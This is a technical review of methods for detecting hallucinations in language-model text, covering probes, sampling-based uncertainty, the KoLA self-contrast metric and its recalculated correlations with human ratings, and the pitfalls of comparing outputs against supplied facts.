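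The method doesn't need the model that wrote the text. A separate detector model reads the passage up to and including the sentence being checked, and writes several possible next sentences. The software adds these to the prompt of an existing detector, which judges the original sentence. NAVER Cloud's *Hallucinations leave a trace* (2026) gives the example "In 1969, the Moon was permanently removed from Earth's orbit." A typical continuation is that artificial satellites have since taken over the Moon's role in stabilizing the Earth's rotation. The absurdity of this continuation is a further clue that the original sentence is false.

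The researchers added four such continuations to three detectors. One prompts the detector model to judge directly whether the sentence is accurate, another is SelfCheckGPT, and the third checks for contradictions between the sentence and alternative versions of it. The table shows the average AUROC over six datasets, with and without the continuations.

| Detector | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
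|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 0.689 → 0.711 | 0.599 → 0.632 | 0.674 → 0.694 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.735 → 0.748 | 0.694 → 0.724 | 0.667 → 0.673 |
| Contradiction | 0.657 → 0.708 | 0.654 → 0.677 | 0.549 → 0.608 |

Every average rose, but mostly by only 0.02 or 0.03, and the best is still below 0.75. Part of the difficulty is that in four of the six datasets, annotators labelled a sentence a hallucination if they found that it contradicted another sample, even though the other sample may have been the false one. Some continuations were also useless; Qwen often produced only "Sure!"

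Continuations take less computation to generate than whole alternative passages, so adding them to SelfCheckGPT can give the same accuracy with less computation overall. *Enhancing Hallucination Detection via Future Context* describes the link between a sentence and its continuations only as a correlation, which is enough for detection even if the sentence doesn't cause the later errors.

### Training a probe

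Sampling infers uncertainty from what a model writes. A probe looks for it in the activations, the numbers that a model computes at each token. The simplest kind is linear:

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations at one layer, w is a list of weights, b is a constant, and σ converts the result to a probability p. Training adjusts w and b until p is high for examples labeled as hallucinations and low for the others. A linear probe adds almost no computation because the model already computes h when it runs.

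The labels take the most work to produce. For trivia questions, software can label the model's answers by comparing them with an answer key. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) avoids truth labels by training the probe to predict semantic entropy, which users can then estimate without sampling. Neither kind of label shows which words are false in a long answer.

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, made labels for that purpose. They asked models more than 20,000 questions on topics such as biology, famous people and court cases, and told them to include as many names, dates and other details as possible. Claude Sonnet 4 then picked out the entities in each answer, searched the web for them, and labeled each as supported, not supported or lacking sufficient information. The last two labels both counted as hallucinations, so a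 true but obscure detail could be wrongly counted as one.

The labels are noisy in other ways too. A human annotator agreed with 84% of them in a sample of 50. When Obeso and colleagues planted errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages, the labeling procedure caught 81% of the errors but also flagged 16% of the entities they hadn't changed. Because the same procedure labeled the test data, wrong labels may account for some of a probe's apparent mistakes and some of its apparent successes.

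The probe reads a layer about 95% of the way through the model and scores every token as the model writes it. An entity's score is the highest score of any of its tokens. Early in training, the probe has to give a high score to every token in an invented entity, but by the end only the highest score matters. In "born in 2002", for example, only the last two digits may be wrong, so the probe shouldn't be penalized for giving "born" a low score.

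Obeso and colleagues also trained a stronger version with *LoRA adapters*, small sets of extra weights inserted into the model's layers. The adapters improve detection but can change what the model writes. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, they kept this change small by penalizing departures from the original model's probabilities, with little loss of accuracy.

The table gives the AUROC for Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, the largest model tested. The probes were not trained on HealthBench, which contains medical questions, or on MATH, which contains mathematics problems.

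| Test | Token entropy | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long answers) | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| HealthBench (long answers) | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| MATH (whole solutions) | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

Linear probes outperform the uncertainty measures by the widest margin on long answers, the case that matters most for free completions. But with the 8-billion-parameter Llama, token entropy beat the linear probe on TriviaQA, 0.94 to 0.92.

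Farquhar and colleagues found the opposite ranking in 2024. Their simple probe averaged 0.69, compared with 0.79 for semantic entropy, and did even worse on unfamiliar kinds of questions. They trained it on 400 questions per dataset, whereas Obeso and colleagues had about 25,000 labeled samples. The larger and more varied training data probably explains much of the difference.

The kind of training data also matters. On short answers, probes trained on long answers scored less than 0.05 below probes trained on short ones. But on long answers, probes trained on trivia scored about 0.10 below probes trained on long answers, however many trivia examples they had. Probes also transferred between models, usually losing only 0.02 to 0.04 on text that another model had written.

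An AUROC of 0.90 still leaves many errors. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of the supported entities in long answers, the best probe caught 72% of the invented ones. Obeso and colleagues also used the probe to interrupt the model as it answered short factual questions, replacing an answer with "I don't know" whenever its probe score was too high. Without interruption, the 70-billion-parameter model attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. Interruption raised accuracy on the remaining answers, but reducing hallucinations meaningfully also meant replacing about half of the correct answers. Obeso and colleagues conclude that the probes aren't yet reliable enough for practical use.

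A focus on entities can miss errors in how a text connects real places to a person, as can a count of unsupported names. The labeling model sometimes marked a whole phrase in these cases, but the probes weren't designed for such errors.

### The first wrong token

Taking the highest score in an entity makes sense because the signs of uncertainty vary across its tokens. In *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, Snel and Oh (2025) used RAGTruth's annotated answers from four open models to test how well simple measures such as token entropy separate hallucinated tokens from others, depending on the token's position in the hallucinated span. The AUROC was close to 0.8 for the first token but only slightly above 0.5, which is chance level, for later ones.

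Suppose a model has no information about Venn's employer and writes "the Royal Aircraft Establishment". Many words could have followed "the", so entropy is high at "Royal". The rest of the name is then easy to predict, so entropy is low there even though the whole name is false. A detector that averages entropy over the whole span therefore dilutes the signal from the one token that reveals the error.

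Snel and Oh's result may not fully apply to claims made from memory, because RAGTruth marks errors against a supplied document. Detection of the first token also varied a lot from one answer to another. The first token of a marked span isn't always the first wrong one. If an annotator marks "born in 2002" when only the year is wrong, the uncertainty should appear at the digits.

### Missing knowledge and contradicted knowledge

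A model can write a falsehood because it never learned the fact, or despite having learned it. *Probing LLM Hallucination from Within* (Lee, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) calls the first kind of text *fabricated*, the second *misaligned*, and text that agrees with what the model has learned *aligned*. Its method, SHINE, distinguishes the three by adding random noise to the numbers that represent the subject's name inside the model and observing how the probabilities of the written tokens change.

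If a model has learned nothing about Clara Venn, blurring her name should barely change the probability of "1962". If it has learned that she arrived in 1957 and writes "1957", blurring the name should make that token less likely. If it writes "1962" despite having learned the right year, blurring the name may make "1962" more likely, because it removes some of the evidence against that year.

Lee, Hsu and colleagues first looked for this pattern in 36 answers from a LLaMA 2 model, 12 each of fabricated, aligned and misaligned text. KL divergence, which measures the overall shift in the model's probabilities, averaged 0.21 for fabricated text, 0.92 for aligned text and 1.36 for misaligned text. The average probability of the written tokens fell by 0.16 in aligned text and by 0.03 in fabricated text, and rose by 0.03 in misaligned text. In an answer about the cough medicine Mucinex, the tokens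 that became more likely were in the false claim that it treats fever and toothaches.

SHINE turns this into two tests. It first classifies the text as fabricated if the overall shift is small. Otherwise, it looks at the tokens whose probability rose most, and classifies the text as misaligned if the rise is large and aligned if even these tokens became less likely. When the change is close to zero, it uses SelfCheckGPT instead. Lee, Hsu and colleagues report that SHINE detected hallucinations better than seven other methods across four models and four datasets.

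The distinction is useful because a model that lacks a fact needs a source, while one that has it may only need a better prompt. But the fabricated examples in the first experiment were all answers about things that don't exist, and answers about real people are harder to classify. A model may have learned that Venn was a chemist without learning when she changed jobs. Blurring her name could then shift many probabilities even though the model invented the date.

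### Confident errors

The main objection to all these methods is that a model can concentrate its probability on one wrong answer and give it consistently. If it wrongly gives 1962 in all ten samples, semantic entropy is 0 and SelfCheckGPT finds no disagreement. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't guarantee factuality, and they exclude consistent errors, such as common misconceptions learned from training data, from their definition of confabulation.

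*Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak et al., 2025) showed that models make confident errors even about facts they have learned. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman et al., 2025) measured how often, using trivia questions that a model had answered correctly six times out of six. When given the same questions with differently worded prompts, the model answered 3–14% of them incorrectly, depending on the model, prompt and dataset. Llama 3.1, for example, had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but switched to the Arctic fox when prompted to give truthful and accurate responses.

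They counted these errors as confident when the model's confidence was above the threshold that best separated wrong answers from right ones. Between 9% and 43% of the errors were confident, depending on the model, the dataset and whether they measured confidence by token probability or semantic entropy. Models trained to follow instructions were often more confident in their errors than the versions without that training. These figures leave out errors on questions that the models had never answered correctly, so they don't give the share of all errors that uncertainty would miss.

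One reply is that confident errors are a minority. Farquhar and colleagues infer that arbitrary errors are a large part of the problem because semantic entropy, which can catch only those errors, outperformed a probe that could in principle catch others too. This inference is weak because the probe had so little training data. The models were also small by current standards, and the mix of errors may have changed since.

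A probe doesn't have to rely on the model's confidence. When a model has learned the right answer but writes a wrong one, its activations may still contain traces of the conflict. Simhi and colleagues found some support for this. Detectors based on uncertainty worked well on errors in general but much worse on confident ones, while a linear probe did only slightly worse on them. Adding more confident errors to the probe's training data improved it further, though it still missed many of them.

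Rewording the question can also help. On one dataset, a model's confident errors under two different prompts overlapped by 13–41%, measured as shared errors divided by all errors in either set. If the sets are similar in size, about a quarter to three-fifths of the confident errors under one prompt were also confident errors under the other. Random sets of the same size, drawn from all the hallucinations under each prompt, overlapped by only 4–14%. Confident errors therefore recur more often than chance would explain, but rewording could still expose many of them.

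These methods work best when the model has learned the truth. If its training text repeated a false date for Venn's arrival at Harwell and never gave the true one, the model would probably write the false date however the question was worded, with activations much like those for a true statement. Only a source outside the model, such as her obituary, could reveal the error.

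## Does using the same model cancel out differences of style?

Claim checkers and self-contrast can both use such a source, so the case for self-contrast depends on its argument that a model writes the free completion (T) and the knowledge-grounded completion (T_k) in the same style. Self-contrast works only if the similarity measure responds more to facts than to wording and the foreknowledge (K) doesn't change how the model writes.

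### The cost of a wrong month

ROUGE-L can score a false date above an accurate paraphrase, as it did with the year of Clara Venn's arrival at Harwell. Suppose T_k contains the invented sentence "The siege began in March 1264 and ended when the garrison surrendered". The same sentence in T with May instead of March scores 0.92. The paraphrase "In March 1264 the castle was surrounded; its defenders gave up" scores 0.35, because only four words match in order.

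ROUGE-L therefore gives a sensible result only if the model describes the same event in nearly the same words each time. One model is more likely to do this than two different authors, but even one model with one prompt varies its wording a lot. In *Understanding Retrieval Augmentation for Long-Form Question Answering*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2023) sampled several answers from the same model to the same question. The average overlap between these answers, in pairs of neighboring words, was only 0.19, compared with 0.03 for answers to different questions.

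KoLA avoids this random variation by always taking the most probable token. But that doesn't make the two completions comparable, because they come from different prompts.

### One author, two prompts

Chen and colleagues studied how documents in the prompt affect a model's writing. They used 271 questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. GPT-3.5 and Alpaca, a small open model, answered the questions with and without documents. Some documents were relevant and had been found by human annotators, the search engine Bing or WebGPT, a model trained to search the web. Others belonged to a different question. The table shows the answers' average length and perplexity, which is higher when another model, here GPT-2-XL, gives the words a lower probability.

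| Documents in the prompt | GPT-3.5, words | GPT-3.5, perplexity | Alpaca, words | Alpaca, perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 219 | 6.1 | 113 | 12.0 |
| From another question | 183 | 6.8 | 121 | 11.9 |
| Found by Bing | 179 | 9.0 | 187 | 10.8 |
| Found by WebGPT | 185 | 11.6 | 145 | 13.3 |
| Found by annotators | 172 | 10.9 | 138 | 13.0 |

Relevant documents made GPT-3.5's answers 34 to 47 words shorter and Alpaca's 25 to 74 words longer. The documents also made GPT-3.5's wording much less predictable, perhaps because, as Chen and colleagues suggest, it copied rare words from them.

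The opposite effects on length are a problem for a benchmark. If added facts changed every model's style in the same way, they would lower every score by a similar amount and the ranking of models would stay the same. But if the effect depends on the model, sim(T, T_k) partly ranks models by how much a longer prompt changes their writing. Using one model for both texts removes the differences between models' usual styles, but not the change in style that K causes.

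The documents also affected the order of information within the answers. Information from early in the documents tended to appear early in the answer, though less strongly when Chen and colleagues shuffled the documents. Because ROUGE-L depends on word order, two texts that contain the same two equally long sentences in opposite orders can score as little as 0.5.

KoLA limits length, so length matters less there, but the two prompts differ in other ways. Yu and colleagues give K as a list with headings for each event's trigger, type and arguments, and a model may carry some of that clipped style into its narrative. In their published example, the list also includes the article's title, so the title may appear only in the prompt for T_k. When a prompt was too long for a model, they removed some of the worked examples. The prompt for T_k is longer, so it could have included only one or two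 examples when the prompt for T included five.

Even trivial changes to a prompt can affect a model's answers. Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025), in *Testing for LLM response differences*, asked a small Llama model whether the statistician RA Fisher was great. It answered yes 87.0% of the time when they wrote the name as "RA Fisher" and 94.8% when they wrote "R.A. Fisher". They drew 168,700 answers to each version, so chance can't explain the gap. (One caption in their paper gives the second question as "Was he a great man?", so the dots may not have been the only change.) If a change that small can shift the answers to a yes-or-no question by about eight percentage points, adding a list of events to a prompt could easily alter the wording of a whole passage for reasons unrelated to the facts.

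### Recalculating the agreement with human ratings

This would matter little if sim(T, T_k) agreed with human judgment, but the published averages for the 21 first-season models don't reproduce its reported correlation of 0.61 with rated faithfulness. The rank correlations below, which Yu and colleagues don't report, are calculated from those averages, with tied models sharing a rank.

| Similarity compared with rated faithfulness | Wikipedia narratives | News and fiction |
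|---|---|---|
| sim(T, T_k), the self-contrast | −0.10 | −0.14 |
| sim(T, R), free text and human text | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| sim(T_k, R), grounded text and human text | 0.38 | 0.41 |

The annotators rated GPT-4 the most faithful, but it has the third-lowest sim(T, T_k) on the Wikipedia narratives, at 19.0 out of 100. BLOOM has one of the four lowest ratings, at 2.00, but the second-highest similarity, at 44.6. These two models fit the expected pattern worst, but leaving both out raises the correlation on the Wikipedia narratives only to 0.12. Averaging the two tasks before ranking the models gives a correlation of −0.05.

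Oddly, the best predictor is sim(T_k, R), even though the annotators rated T, not T_k. Perhaps a model that can turn a list of events into a good story also tends to write well without a list. But with only 21 models, even a correlation of 0.41 is barely distinguishable from zero.

There are several possible reasons for the gap between 0.61 and −0.10:

- *Rounding.* Six of the models share the rating 3.00, so rounding could hide some of the true order. But if we order the tied models in whatever way most favors the self-contrast, the correlation rises only to 0.05 on the Wikipedia narratives and 0.00 on the news and fiction.
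- *Few models.* With 21 models, a 95% interval around −0.10 runs from roughly −0.5 to 0.35. This could explain a difference between two sets of models, but not between two calculations with the same 21 pairs of numbers.
- *Single completions.* Yu and colleagues say that they used the scores and "the model's rank", which suggests a comparison of models. If they instead compared individual completions, the result could be quite different. When a prefix makes the next event easy to guess, T may be both close to T_k and highly rated, whichever model wrote it. A correlation of 0.61 would then mostly show which prefixes are easy.
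- *Different data.* The annotators may have rated completions other than those behind the published similarity scores, or the tables may contain errors.

The paper doesn't show which of these is right. Its tables are inconsistent with the simple reading that models with a higher sim(T, T_k) write more faithfully.

The tables give more support to the other published result, that removing the self-contrast from the overall score reduces its correlation with rated overall quality by 32%. Recalculated in the same way, this correlation falls from 0.14 to 0.12 on the Wikipedia narratives and from 0.26 to 0.12 on the news and fiction. The self-contrast does seem to add something, but the overall score was only weakly correlated with human judgments of quality to begin with.

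### Models that ignore the facts and models that fail to use them

GPT-4's low similarity and BLOOM's high similarity are easier to interpret alongside the other two comparisons. The table gives some ROUGE-L scores, out of 100, for news and fiction in the second season.

| Model | sim(T, R) | sim(T_k, R) | sim(T, T_k) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 23.1 | 47.7 | 25.9 |
| GPT-3 curie | 19.4 | 19.8 | 47.3 |
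| BLOOM | 26.3 | 24.6 | 46.9 |
| Vicuna | 31.2 | 3.2 | 3.7 |
| Tulu | 28.2 | 2.6 | 3.7 |

Giving GPT-4 the facts (K) made its text much more like the human-written text, raising the similarity from 23.1 to 47.7. It also made the text GPT-4 wrote with the facts (T_k) very different from the text it wrote without them (T). GPT-4 therefore gets a low self-contrast score because it used the facts well.

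GPT-3 curie and BLOOM have the highest self-contrast scores of all 28 models, but the list K barely changed how closely curie's text matched the human text, and it made BLOOM's match slightly worse. Much of K's wording comes from the human text, so a model that used K should have come closer to it. Neither model was trained to follow instructions, and both probably made little use of K. They are unlikely to have scored well by predicting the events, because their free completions were no closer to the human text than those of many other models.

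These two models also provide a rough test of the style argument. If a model takes almost nothing from K, its two completions should contain much the same information, and any difference should come mainly from the change of prompt. Their similarity is only about 47 out of 100. The change of prompt alone may therefore remove about half of the similarity, which makes GPT-4's 25.9 less alarming than it would be if the baseline were 100. The comparison is loose because GPT-4 may react to a change of prompt differently from BLOOM.

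Vicuna and Tulu, two small instruction-trained models, show the opposite failure. Vicuna's free completions were closer to the human text than those of all but one other model. Its grounded completions scored 3.2, so low that many of them were probably empty, very short or not in ordinary prose. Two unrelated English passages usually overlap more than that because they share words such as "the" and "of". Vicuna couldn't handle the second prompt, and its self-contrast score of 3.7 would wrongly suggest that it invents nearly everything.

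Yu and colleagues don't explain Vicuna's result. They counted an item as 0 when its prompt was still too long after they removed examples, but length alone can't be the cause, because Vicuna had the same limit of 2,048 tokens as BLOOM. They may also have swapped two rows in their tables. For the first season's news and fiction, they give Vicuna a normal self-contrast score of 28.0 and Llama2-chat a score of 1.0, whereas Llama2-chat scored 37.1 in the second season.

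Software could catch both failures by testing whether T_k contains the events in K before comparing T with T_k, and discarding the pair if most of the events are missing. This would remove many of BLOOM's and Vicuna's pairs but few of GPT-4's. The check is only a proposal, and the remaining pairs would still differ in style.

### Comparing meaning instead of words

An obvious improvement is to extract the events or claims from each completion and compare those. The two descriptions of the siege in March 1264 would then match on the date and the surrender, and the version with May would differ on the date.

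The comparison after extraction also has to ignore wording, because wording can survive extraction. In an example from *Value Over Language Model* (2026), a paper on detecting original contributions in writing, a Llama model condensed an article about a Christmas song and then rebuilt it from the condensed version. The phrase "melancholic melody and heartfelt lyrics" was unchanged after both steps, and so was "mournful melody and sincere lyrics", which had replaced it in a second version of the article. The two versions made the same point, but a comparison of words would still have found a difference. The paper reports that better extraction largely fixes the problem.

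Extraction can also miss events. KoLA's software detects 73% of them. If software with that detection rate missed events at random and independently in T and T_k, it would find a shared event in both texts only 53% of the time (0.73 × 0.73), and the missing matches would look like disagreements.

Testing for entailment avoids the need for matching lists. Testing in only one direction isn't enough, because one text can be vaguer than the other without being wrong. The table compares three possible sentences in T with the original siege sentence in T_k, and gives the results that a good entailment model should produce.

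| Sentence in T | ROUGE-L | Does T_k support it? | Does it support T_k? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The siege began in May 1264 and ended when the garrison surrendered | 0.92 | No, contradicts | No, contradicts |
| In March 1264 the castle was surrounded; its defenders gave up | 0.35 | Yes | Yes |
| The siege began in 1264 | 0.59 | Yes | No, leaves the month and the ending open |

ROUGE-L ranks the false sentence first and the accurate paraphrase last. The entailment verdicts distinguish a contradiction from a difference in wording or a lack of detail. Semantic entropy already uses entailment in both directions to group short answers by meaning. Applying the same two-way check to T and T_k sentence by sentence seems the most promising change to self-contrast, but apparently no one has published a test of it for this purpose. Entailment models can also misjudge long passages, and a mistake about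 one sentence could make that sentence look like a hallucination.

### Subtracting an irrelevant preference

Style also distorts methods that score a text by its probability, because an awkward but accurate sentence can be improbable. She, Geng and colleagues (2022), in *CoP*, tried to remove this effect when checking summaries against their source documents. Masking the source, as CoCo does, leaves a document full of gaps, and they argue that the gaps themselves disturb the model's preference for fluent text. CoP keeps the document intact and adds the summary itself to the prompt. A summarization model scores each token of the summary twice:

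P_diff(yᵢ) = P₂(yᵢ) − P₁(yᵢ)

Here P₁ is the token's log-probability given the document, and P₂ is its log-probability given the document and the summary. With the summary in the prompt, the model can copy every token, so P₂ should always be high. The increase from P₁ to P₂ is small for tokens that the document supports, because they were already probable, and large for unsupported tokens, so a high P_diff is a sign of inconsistency.

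One example shows the intended benefit. A summary about a missing man clumsily repeated the phrase "in the republic of Ireland" but agreed with its source. Another summary was more fluent but falsely described a football match as a draw between Uganda and Uganda. Higher scores mean greater consistency. CoCo wrongly scored the false summary higher, giving it −2.87 and the clumsy one −4.45. CoP scored the clumsy summary higher, giving it −2.28 and the false one −4.12.

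She et al. tested CoP on short BBC-style summaries of 500 XSUM articles, using labels for each token. Without any training, CoP detected inconsistent tokens with an F1 of 63.5 out of 100, compared with 58.9 when using the token's ordinary probability. Training a small set of extra numbers in the prompt on 1,200 labeled examples raised CoP's F1 to 69.3. They set the threshold so that CoP would flag about as many tokens as were actually inconsistent, a number a user wouldn't normally know.

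The results for whole summaries are better evidence about style. On two sets of summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, CoP's correlation with human judgments was at most 0.02 higher than ordinary probability's. On two sets from XSUM, where summaries reword their sources more freely, it was 0.04 and 0.05 higher. This is what we'd expect if the subtraction removes some of the effect of wording. But the correlations on XSUM were only 0.27 and 0.23.

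The subtraction can't remove every effect of style. Suppose a document says that a garrison surrendered in March, and a summary says that it "capitulated" in May. To use invented numbers, putting the summary in the prompt might raise the probability of "capitulated" from 0.05 to 0.90 and that of "May" from 0.02 to 0.90, which gives P_diff values of 2.9 and 3.8. The unusual but accurate verb scores nearly as high as the false month, because both were improbable until the model could copy them. CoP works better for preferences that affect both readings equally.

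In principle, CoP could score a free completion by treating K as the document. She et al. tested it only on summaries, so this use is another proposal.

### A placebo for the facts

Medical trials give some patients a placebo to separate the effect of a drug from the effect of taking a pill. The equivalent here would be a third completion, which the model writes after receiving text with the same length and format as K but no information about what happens next. If T differs from this placebo completion as much as it differs from T_k, the facts in K probably didn't cause the difference between T and T_k.

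Chen and colleagues' documents from other questions work as such a placebo, although that wasn't their main purpose. They averaged 388 words per question, the same as WebGPT's documents. Both sets made GPT-3.5's answers about 35 words shorter, so the relevance of the documents had almost nothing to do with the change in length. But perplexity rose from 6.1 to only 6.8 with the irrelevant documents, compared with 11.6 with WebGPT's. Such a placebo would therefore correct for shorter answers but not for the vocabulary that a model takes from relevant facts.

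The placebo also has to be plausible. When GPT-4 received documents from another question, it often declined to answer, and its average answer fell from 480 words to 37. Even if every word of a 37-word answer appeared in the same order in a 480-word one, ROUGE-L would be only 0.14. For KoLA, a better placebo might be a list of events already described in the prefix, in the same format as K. The instruction to include every event would also have to change, or the model would retell the beginning. Nobody seems to have tested such a control for self-contrast.

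Acharyya and colleagues offer a statistical version of the same idea for yes-or-no questions. They estimate the rate of "yes" answers for several harmless rewordings, then measure how far the rate for a new question is from the nearest of them:

T = min |p̂ⱼ − p̂′|

Here p̂ⱼ is the estimated rate for rewording j, and p̂′ is the rate for the new question. The difference counts only if T exceeds a chosen threshold. For example, if the new question has a rate of 93%, that is six percentage points from the rate for "RA Fisher" but less than two from the rate for "R.A. Fisher", so the change may mean nothing. Using more rewordings makes a false alarm less likely but a real difference easier to miss, since one badly estimated rate may fall close to p̂′ by chance.

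### Several completions for each prompt

A single pair of texts can't show how much of their difference is ordinary variation. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) draws several outputs from each of two prompts. It measures how similar each output from the original prompt is to the others from that prompt, and to each output from the second prompt. If the prompts have the same effect, the two sets of similarities should look alike. The method uses embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, so it's less sensitive to wording than ROUGE-L.

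For self-contrast, the variation among the grounded completions matters too, because K leaves the model less freedom. Suppose we sample five completions from each prompt and get these average similarities:

- 0.30 between two free completions
- 0.50 between two grounded completions
- 0.25 between a free completion and a grounded one

The gap is the average similarity within the two groups minus the similarity across them:

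gap = (0.30 + 0.50)/2 − 0.25 = 0.15

Taken alone, 0.25 overstates how much disagreement K caused, because the free completions also barely agree with each other. The gap of 0.15 is a fairer estimate of what K changed. If K had no effect, all three averages would be about equal and the gap would be near 0.

The size of the drop depends on the baseline. It is 0.05 when measured only against the free completions, as in Rauba and colleagues' comparison. Part of the 0.50 may come from phrases that every grounded completion copied from K, which is again a matter of wording. A placebo would help separate the effect of wording from that of the facts. If the gap between the free completions and five placebo completions were 0.06, about 0.09 would remain for the facts, assuming that the two effects add up.

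To test whether a gap could be due to chance, Rauba and colleagues pool the outputs, randomly split them into two groups many times, and count how often the difference between the groups is at least as large as the observed difference. Testing the gap above this way requires more than a few completions. Six texts can form two groups of three in only 10 ways, so three completions per prompt can't give a p-value below 0.1. With five per prompt, there are 126 ways, and the lowest possible p-value is about 0.008.

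Rauba and colleagues designed their method to detect whether a model's outputs change, not whether they're false. Using it with K and a placebo to find hallucinations is a proposal, and would require 15 completions per prefix instead of two. The embeddings for March and May might also differ little, so it would make sense to compare claims or entailment verdicts instead.

### Synonyms in a probability contrast

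The wording of the evidence can also distort a probability contrast. Suppose T says the garrison "surrendered" in May, and the evidence says it "capitulated" in March. The token probabilities might change as follows (these numbers are invented).

| Token | Without evidence | With evidence | CSR | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| surrendered | 0.60 | 0.25 | 2.71 | −0.35 |
| May | 0.20 | 0.02 | 2.43 | −0.18 |

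The accurate verb looks worse than the false month by both the context sensitivity ratio (CSR) and subtraction. The evidence has moved probability from "surrendered" to "capitulated", which might rise from 0.05 to 0.60, but it hasn't made a surrender less likely.

One proposed correction is to add up the probabilities of words with the same meaning. The combined probability of the two verbs rises from 0.65 to 0.85, as it should when the evidence confirms the surrender. This is harder when the alternatives are phrases, such as "gave up the castle", because a model scores them over several tokens. Another proposal is to reword the evidence several times and average the results, so that the score doesn't depend on the word choice of a single version.

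A simpler restriction is to score only names, dates and numbers, which have fewer synonyms than verbs. This would catch the wrong month but miss a false claim that the garrison had escaped. The signal that Ryu and colleagues obtained by disabling layers might help select names, dates and numbers automatically, though they didn't try it for this purpose. The signal was less concentrated in one group of layers in Qwen than in the other two models they tested.

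## Does a difference from the supplied facts show an error?

Suppose a comparison ignores wording completely and reports only factual differences between the free completion (T) and the foreknowledge (K). It still measures agreement with K, which isn't the same as truth. Take the biography of Clara Venn, the invented chemist, with her obituary as K. All four combinations are possible:

| | The claim in T is true | The claim in T is false |
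|---|---|---|
| T agrees with K | Venn studied chemistry at Manchester, as in the obituary | Venn retired in 1990, as in the obituary, where the year is a misprint for 1991 |
| T differs from K | Venn played the cello in a quartet, which isn't in the obituary | Venn joined Harwell in 1962, but the obituary correctly has 1957 |

A test that treats every difference as an error and all agreement as truth is right in the top-left and bottom-right cells and wrong in the other two. Comparing T with the knowledge-grounded completion (T_k) adds another risk, because T_k can be wrong even when K is right.

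### True statements that K lacks

In KoLA, the benchmark that introduced self-contrast, K contains the events that one human author chose to write about next. For the Battle of Evesham, K has four events, ending with Simon de Montfort's death. A model could reasonably write about a later event instead, such as the Dictum of Kenilworth, which set the terms on which the Crown let surviving rebels recover their lands in 1266. The model's text would be true, but nothing in K would match it. This can happen even when the prefix and K both come from Wikipedia because, as *HalluHard* (2026) points out, a model that writes at length from a Wikipedia-based prompt may draw on knowledge from elsewhere.

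Adding K can also make the model omit true facts from T_k. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* cites a 2024 experiment in which six models read a passage before answering questions that they could answer without it. In over 60% of cases, the models abandoned the answer they had learned, whether or not the passage was relevant. Current models may do better, but a true statement could still appear in T and not in T_k simply because the second prompt was longer.

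Yu and colleagues admit that their score may underrate reasonable new content. This is a serious concession because they define knowledge creation as producing knowledge that is both new and reasonable. A model gets the highest self-contrast score by writing the same thing with and without the supplied facts, K, so originality can only lower the score.

*Valuable Hallucinations* (2025) goes further and argues that invented content can be useful even if nobody can currently verify it, such as a description of a building that someone could later construct. This is a good reason to accept invention in a design proposal, but not in a biography, where readers will take an invented event as a report of what happened.

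### Events after training

KoLA's news articles appeared after most of the tested models had finished training. Suppose the prefix describes the start of a trial, the jury acquits in T, and the real jury convicted. T's claim is false and presented as fact, so it is a factual hallucination. But the difference doesn't show that the model is bad at recalling facts, because the verdict wasn't in its training text. Agreement with K wouldn't show that the model knew the verdict either, since picking one of two verdicts at random would match K half the time.

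Liu and colleagues warn that software shouldn't turn "X is likely true" into "X is true" when it extracts claims. For example, if a model writes that the jury was likely to acquit and the software records that the jury acquitted, a conviction would contradict the extracted claim without refuting the model's forecast.

But much of the information in a new article is old. Yu and colleagues' annotators confirmed about 2,700 simple facts from 500 newly published news and fiction texts, and judged only 459 (17%) to be absent from earlier sources. Many of the others were facts such as a person's citizenship. A contrast on new articles therefore tests both memory and forecasting. Separating the two requires judging which facts are new, and the annotators agreed only moderately on this (a Cohen's kappa of 0.55, where 1 is perfect agreement).

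### Fiction

The other new texts in KoLA are stories, many of them fan fiction. Suppose Sherlock Holmes marries Irene Adler in one of them, but sails to Brazil instead in T. K records one fan's choice of plot, so a departure from it is not an error about the world, or even about Conan Doyle's stories, where neither event happens.

Some statements about fictional places are neither true nor false. Liu and colleagues give the example of Freedonia, the country in the Marx Brothers film *Duck Soup*. They classify a model's claim that two million people live there as unknown, because nothing establishes the population.

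Stories can still contain errors. In T, a character who died in the prefix might be alive again, or the Thames might run through Manchester. A reader can catch the first error by checking the prefix and the second by checking a map, without using K. Ravichander and colleagues left creative tasks out of HALoGEN, their hallucination benchmark. KoLA combines news and fiction in a single score, so readers can't exclude the stories from its results.

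### Agreement on something false

Reference answers go out of date. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) illustrates factual contradiction with a response that said 19 EU countries use the euro, which annotators had corrected to 20. The number rose to 20 when Croatia adopted the euro in 2023, and to 21 when Bulgaria did in January 2026. If K still had 20, a check against K would mark the correct answer, 21, as an error and accept 20.

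Even up-to-date sources can conflict. Ravichander and colleagues chose one "source of truth" for each task and acknowledge that a different choice could lead to different verdicts.

An error in K is also likely to appear in T_k, since models usually follow a document when they have only one. They may do so even when they know the correct answer. *Knowledge After Collapse* (Dutta, Patil and Bajaj, 2026) tested eight small open models on questions they had answered correctly in two different wordings. A simulated user insisted on a false answer up to four times. Depending on the model, between 52% and 96% of the correct answers changed to the false one. A list of facts may influence a model less than a persistent user does. But if a false K has the same effect, T will be right, T_k will be wrong, and the difference between them will wrongly count against T.

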